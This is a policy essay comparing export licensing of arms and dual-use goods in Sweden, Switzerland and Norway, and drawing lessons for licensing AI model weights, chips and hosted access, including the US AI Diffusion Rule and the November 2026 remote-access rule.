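# Arms and dual-use export licensing in Sweden, Switzerland and Norway, and what it suggests for controlling the spread of frontier AI

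## What an export licence is and what it would control in AI

An export licence is a government's permission to send a listed item, or to give listed knowledge or help, to a named foreign recipient. Governments use licences mainly for weapons and for civilian goods that armies and weapons programmes can also use, and a company that exports a listed item without one commits a crime. Sweden, Switzerland and Norway have run licensing systems for decades, with published rules, yearly figures and a number of public scandals. The United States has for some years required licences for advanced AI chips. In 2026 it went further, with a directive in June on two models made by the company Anthropic and a rule in November on remote access to chips. The older European systems can help show what such licensing involves, because each step has had years to work or go wrong.

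Norway's regulations define a licence as authorisation "to export specific products, technology or services to a legal or natural person" (English text in Permanent Delegation of Norway to the OSCE, *Questionnaire on Participating States' Policy and/or National Practices and Procedures*, 2025). A licence therefore covers a specific item going to a specific recipient. A company licensed to sell a radar to the Finnish air force may not sell the same radar to anyone else under that licence. A signed contract or a payment received is not grounds for granting a licence, and exporters should state in every contract that the sale depends on getting one.

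In practice, export licences often cover more than one recipient. Sweden issues individual licences for a set quantity to one recipient in one country, and global licences for several recipients in several countries without a set quantity. According to the Swedish Government's *Strategic Export Controls in 2025* (2026), its yearly report to parliament, the licensing office processed 808 individual and 723 global applications for military equipment in 2025. Sweden also has general licences, which let a supplier make many deliveries within the European Economic Area without applying, provided it gives four weeks' notice before the first use.

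The laws also differ in whether they presume refusal or approval. Swedish law bars the export of military equipment unless there are security or defence policy reasons for it and no conflict with Sweden's foreign policy or international obligations. This bar is lower than it sounds, because the Swedish Government holds that exports sustain the country's defence industry and that every deal therefore has defence or security reasons behind it. Swiss law on dual-use goods presumes approval. Under Article 27 of the Goods Control Ordinance, in the English text on droit-bilingue.ch, an unofficial edition of Swiss law, the licensing office must approve an application unless there is evidence of a ground for refusal, and unclear cases go to several ministries for a joint decision. Whoever writes a rule for AI models will have to choose between these presumptions. The choice will matter a great deal,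 because there is usually little evidence of what a new model can do in the wrong hands when the application comes in.

### Military equipment and dual-use items

Military equipment means items designed or modified for military use. The term in Swiss law is "war materiel", and in Norwegian law it is "defence-related products". According to BAZG's *SECO* (2025), a customs sheet for exporters, the Swiss definition covers weapons, ammunition and equipment built or altered specifically for combat and not normally used by civilians. It also covers a single component if it recognisably has no civilian use in that form.

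A dual-use item is a good, software or a technology made for civilian use that can also serve military or weapons purposes. SECO's *Legal Basis and forms* gives machine tools as its example, and *Neutralität und Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial* (2026), a factsheet from the Swiss foreign ministry (EDA), gives drones. Switzerland also has an intermediate class of "special military goods", such as training aircraft and simulators, which have a military design but do not count as war materiel. It controls them under the same law as dual-use goods.

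The state knows more about exports of military equipment than about exports of dual-use items. A Swedish company needs a licence even to make or supply military equipment, and it must declare every delivery abroad. Sweden requires neither for dual-use items. The company itself works out whether its product is on the control list, most sales within the EU need no licence, and an EU general licence covers most listed items going to nine other countries, including the United States and Japan. As a result, the Swedish Government does not have full data on actual dual-use exports. A general-purpose AI model written for civilian customers would be treated as dual-use unless someone adapted it for combat. Under rules like Sweden's, the licensing office would know which licences it had granted but not what had left the country.

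### Three licensing authorities

In Sweden the Inspectorate of Strategic Products (ISP), an independent agency, decides on export licences. It applies the Military Equipment Act of 1992 and, for dual-use items, an EU regulation of 2021 and a supplementary Swedish act of 2000. The defence research agency and the signals intelligence agency give it technical advice, and the security service and military intelligence pass it information. A separate agency licenses nuclear material.

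Sweden exported military equipment worth just over SEK 28 billion to 61 countries in 2025. About 80 per cent of it went to 39 countries that the Government treats as established defence and security partners. The United States bought the most, followed by Hungary and Brazil, which mainly bought Gripen fighter aircraft. In the same year, 559 companies, public bodies and private individuals held licences to make or supply military equipment, about three times as many as in 2018. Of these, 94 exported, 277 sold only inside Sweden and 188 reported no sales. Most of the growth came from subcontractors, so the ISP supervises a supply chain as well as exporters. It made 50 compliance visits in 2025 to military and dual-use companies combined.

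In Switzerland, the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), part of the economics ministry, licenses exports of arms under the War Materiel Act and of dual-use and special military goods under the Goods Control Act of 1996. According to SECO's *Armaments*, the War Materiel Act is meant to keep exports in line with Switzerland's obligations and foreign policy and to maintain a defence industry that fits the country's needs. According to SECO's *Legislation*, SECO consults the foreign ministry on export licences, and other departments where the application calls for it, and if they cannot agree, the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, decides. The Federal Council also decides any case of substantial importance to foreign or security policy. Swiss firms exported war materiel worth CHF 948.2 million to 64 countries in 2025, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss arms exports jump 43% to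 CHF948 million*.

Norway has the youngest authority, the Directorate for Export Control and Sanctions (DEKSA), which took over licensing from the Foreign Ministry on 1 January 2025. The ministry still writes the rules and hears appeals against DEKSA's decisions. One law, the Export Control Act of 1987, covers both military and dual-use items, and it applies to services as well as goods.

The directorate's first year is a warning about capacity. According to its annual report, *Årsrapport 2025*, DEKSA inherited a backlog of about 400 cases, received 3,971 new ones and ended the year with 32 permanent staff. Between February and November the median handling time rose from 19 to 33 days for military equipment and from 27 to 65 days for dual-use items, even though staff had cleared most of the backlog by the summer. DEKSA attributes the increase to more applications, harder ones, and building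 a new case system while deciding cases. Handling times for Ukraine applications rose only from 10 to 12 days, which suggests that a small office can keep priority cases moving quickly but not all its cases at once. A 65-day wait would be long for an AI developer that releases a new model every few months.

### Weights, chips and hosted access

A licensing officer would deal with AI in three forms, and the physical differences between these forms matter more for licensing than the differences between models.

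Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has the file can run the model, given enough chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Copying the file leaves the original intact. A licence can therefore control weights only before the file leaves the exporter. Swedish inspectors check on some of the missiles their country has exported by travelling to the recipient state and counting them. Finding a file on the right server doesn't show whether there are copies elsewhere, and a recipient who returns the file may have kept a copy. An open-weight model, which the developer publishes for anyone to download, has no named recipient to license.

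Compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that hold them, is much closer to what these offices already handle. Chips are physical objects, so an officer can write a quantity on the licence, a customs official can compare it with the shipment, and an inspector can later count the chips on site. A large cluster is hard to hide because it needs a great deal of electricity and cooling. Chips also age, so a buyer who wants to keep up has to apply again, which gives the exporting state another chance to refuse. The weak point is that a customer in a third country can rent time on a data centre over the internet, and counting the chips will not reveal this.

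With hosted access, customers send requests to a model and receive answers through an app or a programming interface, while the model's weights stay on the provider's computers. The provider can record each customer's requests and cut off an account within minutes, whereas an arms exporter cannot disable a rifle it has already shipped. But there is no shipment to license, only small transactions with a very large number of customers. Individual licences would be unworkable. Something like the Swedish global licence might work, with the provider doing most of the checking. Control is also incomplete, because customers keep the answers and can use a large collection of them to train their own models.

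As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. Sweden, Switzerland and Norway mostly buy access to these models or host data centres that run on imported chips, whereas in the arms trade they are usually the suppliers. Sweden can set terms for the Gripen fighter because Swedish engineers build it, but a Swedish licence for frontier AI would mostly govern the re-export of technology that another government had already allowed out.

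### The order of the steps

Well before shipping a product, a company classifies it against the control lists. In Sweden, it can ask the ISP about doubtful cases. If the product is not listed but the company has reason to suspect a use of concern, such as a chemical weapons programme, a catch-all clause may still require a licence.

For military equipment, the company next needs permission to be in the business at all. Switzerland calls this permission a general licence, whereas a Swedish general licence covers deliveries. SECO grants the Swiss licence after consulting the Federal Intelligence Service. A Swiss company must also prove that it has a reliable internal control system. SECO's *Electronic licences for export control (ELIC) via EasyGov* explains this requirement to applicants.

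Sweden also exercises much of its control through two early checks. Companies report their marketing abroad and meet the ISP regularly to discuss where they hope to sell. An exporter may also ask for a written preliminary decision, which is not binding. In 2025 the ISP issued 17 of these, covering 36 countries, and three were negative. For sensitive cases the ISP's director-general can consult the Export Control Council, on which every party in parliament has a seat. The company must then notify the ISP at least four weeks before making a binding offer or signing a contract, and the ISP can forbid it to go ahead. The ISP received 509 such notifications in 2025 and banned one tender.

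The exporter then applies for the licence, identifying the item and the recipient and supplying evidence about use. Norway issues no licence without adequate documentation of end use, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *What is Norway's export control system?* (2025). The licensing office assesses the destination country, checks the buyer and the end user (the person or body that will use the item), and consults the ministries and agencies concerned. SECO's *General information* gives usual processing times of two weeks for a simple case and six weeks for one that needs consultation. A case that goes to the Federal Council can take several months.

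The office then grants the licence, often with conditions such as a ban on re-export without consent, or refuses it. The number of refusals is a poor guide to how strict a system is. Norway's DEKSA refused 66 applications in 2025 and granted 2,475 licences. Sweden's ISP issued one formal refusal for military equipment, over Vietnam, and that was the banned tender, so it turned down no full application. DEKSA's count includes dual-use items, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but most of the gap probably comes from the Swedish marketing meetings, where the ISP delivers most of its negative answers informally. This saves companies time, but an informal no leaves no decision for anyone outside to count or appeal.

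The exporter shows the licence to customs at the border. An AI licence would often have to do without this check, which the older systems rely on, because a file sent over the internet does not pass through customs as chips do. After delivery, the exporter reports what it sent. Norway requires these reports every quarter and requires exporters to keep their records for at least ten years. The exporting state may inspect some of the delivered items. It may also suspend or withdraw the licence, which Norway can do if the exporter breaks the terms or if conditions in the recipient country change enough to undo the grounds for granting it.

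## Writing the list of items that need a licence

A company can classify its product only if the control list is precise enough for an engineer to check the product against it. Entries therefore use measurable properties or design features, and much of the drafting goes into exclusions. For example, the entry for smooth-bore guns in Sweden's list of military equipment (Swedish Government, 2025) excludes hunting and sporting guns unless they are fully automatic or have a special military design. It also excludes guns from before 1938 and the devices that slaughterhouses use on livestock.

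Sweden takes nearly all of its military list from the EU Common Military List, whose 22 categories run from small arms to military software and technology. According to the Swedish Government, it adds three items: nuclear explosive devices and their special parts, fortification facilities, and certain chemical agents. Norway's List I has the same content as the EU list. Under the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regulations relating to the export of defence-related products, dual-use items* (2025), military products need a licence "regardless of their current condition", so a broken weapon still needs one.

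Switzerland splits its controlled items between the War Materiel Act and the Goods Control Act. The Goods Control Act presumes approval, so a training aircraft is easier to export as a special military good under that law than as war materiel.

EU countries share one list of dual-use items, Annex I of the EU Dual-Use Regulation. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025) runs to about 250 pages and combines the controls agreed in several international supplier groups, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which some forty states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. Norway copies Annex I as its List II and has a further appendix of dual-use items. Each entry has a code, such as 3A901, in which 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment. In other codes, D stands for software and E for technology, which means the know-how for developing, making or using a product.

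### Catch-all clauses

No list can name everything that a weapons programme might buy, so the EU regulation also has rules for unlisted items. Under Article 4, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the licensing authority warns that it may be used in a chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programme. A licence is also needed if the authority warns that the item may have a military use in a country under an arms embargo, or may become a part for military equipment that left the EU without a licence. An exporter who knows of such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. The rule covers technology as well as goods, so Stockholm University's *Export control and dual-use items* explains the part on weapons programmes to researchers.

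Article 5 works the same way for cyber-surveillance tools, which are specially designed to watch people covertly through their data and communications. It applies when the likely use involves internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Article 9 lets a member state make a national list of otherwise unlisted items that need a licence on grounds of public security or human rights. Article 10 lets other member states use that list. If Sweden lists an item, the Dutch authority can require a licence for it by telling a Dutch exporter that the intended use raises the same concerns.

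Swiss law also has a catch-all for weapons of mass destruction. Norway's catch-all clauses are probably the broadest of the three. They cover any product, technology or service for military use in a country at war or under threat of war. They also cover anything that may directly build up another state's military capability in a way that conflicts with key Norwegian security interests. In these clauses, "technology" includes any technical data or assistance, so model weights and hosted AI services both seem to be covered.

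A catch-all clause is limited by what the exporter or the authority knows about the buyer. A machine-tool maker sells to a few dozen factories and can ask what they make. An AI provider with a million customers can't do this, and a developer who sends model weights to a foreign hospital has no reason to suspect a weapons use, even if someone later steals the weights for that purpose.

Norway also exempts "information in the public domain" from all these requirements, including the catch-all clauses. Notes to the EU list exempt technology and software that anyone may obtain and pass on freely. An open-weight model seems to meet that description once the developer has published it. It is less clear whether the act of publishing needs a licence. In 2012 the Dutch government required Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam who had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, to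 get a licence before sending his paper to the American journal *Science*. He applied under protest and received it. A district court ruled in 2013 that he had needed the licence, and an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving the question open. If the EU ever listed model weights, a developer in Stockholm who wanted to publish them would face the same question.

### AI chips on the lists

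Sweden introduced its first national dual-use list on 1 November 2025, after disagreement in the supplier groups had blocked new international controls. The Swedish Government's proposal, *En nationell kontrollförteckning över produkter med dubbla användningsområden*, gave public security and the aims of international export control cooperation as the list's purpose. *Export Control Update* (2025), by the law firm MAQS, explains that the list applies only to exports to countries outside the EU. The list covers metal 3D printers with particular control systems, quantum computers above certain sizes and accuracies, and know-how for the newest transistor designs.

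The Swedish Government's ordinance *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (2000:1217) om kontroll av produkter* (2025) also covers AI chips. Under entry 3A901.c, a chip needs a licence if it can exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips and devices and has a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation. The ordinance gives the example of a chip with two processors that each perform 200 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400.

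Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. This is below the Swedish threshold, so exporting an A100 from Sweden needs no licence under this entry, although US re-export rules still apply. Its successor, the H100, has a TPP of about 15,800, well above the Swedish threshold. Both chips exceed the main US threshold of 4,800. A separate Swedish entry, 4A902, covers computers that contain the listed chips, and 4E902 covers the know-how to develop, make or use them.

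The EU list followed in stages. The November 2025 update added advanced computing circuits such as field-programmable logic devices (chips whose wiring the user can reconfigure), according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported a further update in September 2026, which included some chips with digital processing units. That update took effect on 20 November 2026, according to the software company AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

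Neither Annex I nor Sweden's national list has an entry for model weights, and Switzerland's dual-use list draws on the same international agreements as Annex I. Weights also fit poorly into the categories these lists use, so anyone who wants to list them will have to define them first. Software means programs, but a weights file is a very large table of numbers that a fairly short program reads. Technology, in the Norwegian definition, means the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use goods, which describes a blueprint better than it describes a trained model.

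### The intrusion software entry

Governments have tried to list one kind of code that both attackers and defenders use. In December 2013 the Wassenaar states added controls related to "intrusion software", after reports that European companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The definition covered software that was specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that could either extract or change data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside.

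The drafters listed the systems and software for creating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. In practice this meant the control panel that a spyware company sells to a police force, and the know-how behind the product. The drafters left out the intrusion software itself, so the owner of an infected phone did not become an exporter by carrying it across a border.

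The EU added the controls to Annex I at the end of 2014. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed its own version, and security researchers objected strongly. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually writes a small piece of code that exploits it, as proof, and sends this to the program's maker with an explanation. If the maker is abroad, the explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. The researcher also has to report the flaw quickly, because an attacker may find it while the licence application is being reviewed. Google said that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, some for its own staff to talk to one another across borders. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Japan that autumn because of the legal difficulties.

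Defenders of the entry replied that it was aimed at spyware vendors and that published research was exempt. The exemption didn't help much, because it protected researchers who published a flaw immediately but not those who took the more careful approach of reporting it privately first so that the maker could fix it.

The Commerce Department dropped its proposal, and the United States renegotiated the controls with its partners. In December 2017 the Wassenaar states exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the software entry to "command and control" of intrusion software and excluded ordinary update tools that run with the owner's permission. The United States put its version into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original listing.

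The entry did give governments some power over the spyware trade, and Italy withdrew Hacking Team's broad export authorisation in 2016. But an entry only means that an official must decide whether to license an export. Israel also controls spyware exports, and it licensed the sale of NSO Group's Pegasus to governments that used it against journalists.

A similar problem would arise with AI. If a list covered "technology for developing" dangerous models, a literal reading would include a safety tester's report on how to get round a model's safeguards. The 2017 exemptions suggest exempting the activity (disclosing a flaw to the developer) instead of trying to distinguish good code from bad. It would be better to include that exemption in the first version of the list.

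### The US attempt to list model weights

In January 2025 the United States made the only attempt to put model weights themselves on a control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs dual-use export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a new entry, 4E091, placed weights under technology, and defined them as "parameters", meaning any value that a model learns during training.

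The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Later training such as fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. BIS called computing power a reasonable proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available. It set the line at 10^26 because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would achieve little.

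BIS planned to refuse most applications, reasoning that one diverted copy could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model. It presumed approval for 18 partner countries, and a licence exception let companies based there receive weights without applying if they met security conditions. Sweden and Norway were on the list but Switzerland was not, so a company in Zurich would have needed a licence that BIS expected to refuse. The rule also applied to weights that a foreign developer trained abroad on chips made with US technology, so a Swedish company training a model of this size in Sweden would almost certainly have come under US jurisdiction.

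Open-weight models were exempt. BIS judged that their benefits to small companies, researchers and safety testers outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained above the threshold. As a result, a developer needed permission to send a file to one laboratory in Zurich, but not to post the same file online. The exemption makes sense for weights that are already public, since anyone can download them. For a model that is still private, it leaves the most consequential export decision, whether to publish the weights, to the developer.

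The entry also exempted further training of open models, up to 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the original training, whichever was higher. A company could take an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, add 5 × 10^25 more, and export the result without a licence, even if it kept the new model private.

Estimating the number of operations used to train a model helps show whether the threshold would cover it. A common method multiplies the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) by the number of tokens in its training data, then by six. The factor of six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process a token and four to work out the corrections to the parameters.

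| Model | Weights at release | Training operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, largest version (EvolutionaryScale, 2024) | Closed | About 1.1 × 10^24, by the company's figure | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Open | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | Open | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Grok 3 (xAI, 2025) | Closed | Roughly 4 to 5 × 10^26, by the research group Epoch AI's estimate | 400–500% |

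Of these four, only Grok 3 is above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 was exempt as an open model, but a closed model built in the same way would also have fallen well below the threshold. This matters because V3 was the basis for DeepSeek-R1, which came out a week after the rule took effect and matched OpenAI's best public model on several mathematics and coding tests. The largest version of ESM3, which designs proteins, was closed, but its training used only about a hundredth of the threshold. The US government had already allowed for this difficulty in a 2023 executive order, which set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but 4E091 had no lower threshold for biology.

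The threshold probably also missed small models trained on material written by very large ones. Preparing data did not count as training, so a small model's total would have included little or none of the computation used to write that material.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to keep the entry up to date by also exempting closed models less powerful than the best open one. Its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), described the exemption as applying even to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The legal text used a more awkward test, which exempted a model trained with fewer operations than the number "needed to train" one as capable as the best open model on widely used benchmarks.

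Suppose an open model matches a closed one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. If officials use that figure, closed models trained with less leave the list. If better methods let the open model's developer use only 3 × 10^24, a literal reading exempts no closed model above the threshold, although anyone can download a model as capable as the closed one. Exporters could classify their own models or ask BIS for a ruling. Under the first, more generous reading, the reach of the US entry would have depended on what foreign developers chose to publish. With open models only some months behind, the entry would have covered little beyond the newest closed models.

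This was never tested. Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but BIS told its enforcement officials beforehand not to enforce them, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reported. The entry stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips in foreign data centres, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) confirms that 4E091 was removed too, and attributes the earlier retreat to protests from industry and allied governments over the rule as a whole. This history shows that a worldwide licensing scheme was politically hard to sustain, but it is little evidence of whether an entry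 for weights could work. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it used a directive on those models, not a list entry.

### Listing models by capability

The alternative is to list models by what they can do. An entry might cover the weights of any model that, with its safeguards removed, can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software or guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. This would be closer to how the rest of the list works. Sweden's chip entry covers chips based on their performance, whatever they cost to design, whereas 4E091 covered models based on the computation used to make them. A capability entry could cover a small, efficient model with dangerous abilities and leave out a large one that is bad at dangerous tasks.

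The main difficulty is measuring a model's abilities. A chip's TPP comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, so two engineers will get the same figure. A model's score depends on the prompts, the tools it may use, the time it has and the skill of the tester, and an exporter who wants a low score can test badly. The exporter also needs to know before sending the file whether it needs a licence, but new methods may raise the model's abilities afterwards. Training compute has an advantage as a measure because a developer knows its compute budget before training begins.

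The two measures could be combined. A compute threshold, set low enough to include efficient models, would determine which developers must have their models tested, and the test results would determine which weights need a licence. A separate, lower threshold could apply to biology. The authority would have more work and would need its own testers or testers on loan from a technical agency, much as Sweden's defence research agency advises the ISP now. The tests would also need revising more often than Annex I, which the EU normally updates once a year.

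Even with a good test, a general-purpose model has no separate military version to list. Military lists can separate a fully automatic gun from a hunting gun because the two differ physically. The same model weights that help a hospital find flaws in its network can help an intelligence service break into one. Removing a feature before export, as a manufacturer might remove a targeting system from an aircraft, offers little protection with a model. BIS noted in 2025 that safeguards are easier to remove once someone has the weights.

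A list can separate military from civilian items for some things related to a model. The Common Military List has a category for software, which should cover a version that a company has adapted to select targets, and a list could include the tools that connect a model to a weapon. For the general model itself, a drafter can only set the capability level at which it needs a licence. The officer who examines the recipient then has to judge whether the use would be military.

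## Deciding what counts as an export

A control list specifies which items need a licence, but the law must also define which acts count as exporting them. A Swedish engineer can help a foreign army without shipping anything, for instance by emailing it radar drawings or teaching its technicians to repair a radar. Lawyers call such exports intangible transfers. Apart from chips, nearly everything an AI company could export would leave the country this way.

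Sweden applies the EU Dual-Use Regulation, which counts sending listed software or technology out of the EU by email or other electronic means as an export. Describing the technology over the telephone, or making it available electronically to people outside the EU, also counts. If the EU listed model weights, a developer in Stockholm would probably export them by putting the file on a server and giving a customer in Seoul the password, even if the customer never downloaded the file.

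### Manufacturing rights and technical help in Sweden

Sweden's Military Equipment Act covers the ability to make a weapon as well as the weapon itself. A Swedish company needs a licence to grant or sell a foreign party the right to manufacture military equipment, or to sign an agreement to develop it jointly. India has made the Carl-Gustaf, a Swedish shoulder-fired weapon, under a manufacturing agreement since the 1970s. Brazil's order for Gripen fighters also included know-how, and the manufacturer, Saab, trained several hundred Brazilian engineers and technicians in Sweden so that the Brazilian firm Embraer could assemble some of the aircraft.

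A manufacturing right is the closest thing in arms licensing to a file of model weights. A state that licenses the export of a hundred missiles knows how many it has allowed out, but once a foreign factory can build them, the number depends on the factory. The licensing office then has to predict how the licensee will behave over decades. Weights are even harder to control because copying them takes almost no resources, while a missile factory still needs explosives, machine tools and skilled staff. But the recipient needs chips to run a model, so a state that controls chips can limit how many copies the recipient runs at once.

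The Swedish act also covers technical assistance, such as repair, testing, training or advice, whether written or spoken. The EU regulation has a similar rule for dual-use items when the assistance would serve one of the uses named in its catch-all clause. This rule applies even inside the EU if the recipient is a temporary visitor from outside.

Technical assistance is much harder to notice than a shipment. In March 2012 Swedish Radio reported that the Swedish Defence Research Agency, which also advises the ISP, had for years helped Saudi Arabia plan a missile factory, partly through a front company. The defence minister, Sten Tolgfors, resigned within weeks. Customs officers could not have caught this assistance because the agency was supplying plans and expertise.

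### Services, researchers and cloud storage in Norway

Norway requires licences for some services that involve no listed product. Section 5 of the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regulations relating to the export of defence-related products* (2025) covers services related to listed items and any other service that may directly help to develop a country's military capability. It applies to work done abroad and to work done in Norway for use abroad. A retired officer who trains a foreign navy's submarine crews would need a licence. On a natural reading, a company in Oslo whose hosted AI model plans air strikes for a foreign general staff would need one too.

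This is probably a better way to control hosted AI for military customers than listing weights. The licence is for the service, so nobody has to classify the model, and it doesn't matter that the weights stay in Norway. The word "directly" is hard to apply, though. An army that uses a chatbot to write job advertisements gains little military capability from it, but the same subscription could also help its programmers write targeting software, and the provider may not know how the army is using it.

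The rules also cover what foreigners learn inside Norway. American law calls the release of controlled technology to a foreign national within the country a deemed export, and Norwegian universities have to check for similar transfers when they hire researchers or admit doctoral students. *Export control of technology transfer and international sanctions*, guidance from HK-dir, Norway's directorate for higher education and skills, uses technology readiness levels for this check, which run from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system in working use). Listed technology at levels 5 to 9 needs a licence, levels 1 and 2 are exempt, and institutions must assess levels 3 and 4 case by case.

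Universities, health trusts and certain research institutes may share dual-use and other critical technology in Norway with citizens of EEA and NATO countries without a licence. Sharing with Norwegian citizens needs no licence either, even if they hold a second nationality. The exemption for EEA and NATO citizens does not cover the catch-all clauses, so a university with reason to believe a Danish guest is collecting knowledge for a weapons programme must still apply. Based on Swedish and American estimates, HK-dir assumes that fewer than ten per cent of research projects should apply and that about two per cent will raise problems.

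These rules would be awkward for an AI developer whose staff come from many countries. An Indian engineer in Oslo could need a licence to work on a listed model, while a Dutch colleague at a university would not. Citizenship is easy to check but is a poor guide to whether a person will leak a file. Judging each person instead would take far longer, and some applicants would come under suspicion on little evidence.

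HK-dir's rule for cloud storage is more useful. Uploading listed technology to a cloud service is not an export until someone authorises read access for a foreign national, and whoever authorises it counts as the exporter. An AI company could apply this to weights fairly easily, since it can log who has permission to read the file. The rule would not cover hosted access, because the customer never reads the weights. It also would not stop theft, because a thief gets access without anyone authorising it.

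HK-dir also tells anyone who publishes research to check whether the text contains licensable technology and, if so, to apply for a licence. This suggests that in Norway the exemption for public information does not protect the first publisher, a question the Dutch bird flu case left open. If Norway listed model weights, a developer in Oslo would need a licence to release an open-weight model.

### Pilatus and support for aircraft already sold

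Several Swiss laws cover the export of know-how and services. The War Materiel Act requires a licence for contracts that transfer essential know-how about war materiel to someone abroad, but exempts routine maintenance and repair of equipment whose export Switzerland has already approved. The Goods Control Act covers technology and software as well as physical goods. A third law, on private security services provided abroad, came into force in 2015. Parliament wrote it mainly to regulate private military companies, after the British firm Aegis set up a holding company in Basel, but it also covers logistical support for foreign armed forces. A company must declare such work to the foreign ministry, which can forbid it.

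Pilatus, a Swiss aircraft manufacturer, sold PC-21 training aircraft to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates under export licences. In 2017 it signed a contract to support 55 Saudi aircraft with technical help, spare parts and troubleshooting. Both countries were then fighting in the war in Yemen. In June 2019 the foreign ministry decided that Pilatus had provided logistical support to armed forces without declaring it, and that its work in the two countries conflicted with Swiss foreign policy. The ministry gave the company 90 days to withdraw. Pilatus contested the ban before the Federal Administrative Court.

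One objection to the ban is that SECO approved the aircraft knowing that aircraft need maintenance. Buyers who expect Switzerland to cut off support after delivery may buy elsewhere. But a sale is a single decision, while support helps the customer's air force for as long as it continues, so a government has good reason to review it when the customer goes to war. Both arguments are sound, and the trouble arose because two ministries applied two laws to the same aircraft. A revised ordinance, in force since January 2021, defines logistical support more precisely and coordinates the declaration duty with export licensing.

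An AI export would raise the same problem. A developer that sends weights to a foreign ministry will often send engineers too, to adapt the model to the ministry's data and connect it to other systems. If one office licenses the weights and another rules on the engineers' work, they can reach opposite decisions. It would be simpler for the original licence to state which support it covers and for how long. Stopping support would hurt an AI customer less than an air force, because a model keeps running without support, while a PC-21 eventually stops flying without spare parts.

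### Remote use of software in US law

For many years the United States did not treat remote use of software or chips as an export. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, a written answer to a company's question, BIS concluded that providing grid or cloud computing capacity is not subject to the export rules, because the provider sends the customer no controlled goods, software or technology. In a 2011 opinion it concluded that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licences for foreign nationals who maintained its servers, because the provider was not exporting the customers' data. In 2014 BIS applied the same reasoning to software that customers use through the internet without downloading it.

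Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, explains that, as a result, a foreigner could use software on an American server without an export taking place, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Data centres could also rent out chips to customers in countries where shipping the same chips required a licence. For example, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's H100 chips could rent a thousand of them in Malaysia.

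The position made sense for ordinary business software, where the worry was that a customer might copy the program. Chip customers want computation, which they can get as well by renting as by owning. BIS tried to address this in May 2025 with guidance that a licence may be required when a provider knows that a customer from an arms-embargoed country will train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A January 2026 rule that allowed some chip sales to China also required recipients to screen remote users as a condition of the licence.

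Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control a foreign person's remote access to an item over a network, as well as the item's export. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate had not passed it by early December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, still listed it as pending legislation.

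### The November 2026 rule, step by step

BIS went ahead without the new power. Its interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026, soon after *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported on the closing of the rental loophole and on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to American chips. The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer the chips when the data centre will rent large amounts of computing power to certain companies. Some news reports describe it as making remote access an export, but BIS kept the old idea that an export involves an item and made the data centre's customers the reason for requiring a licence.

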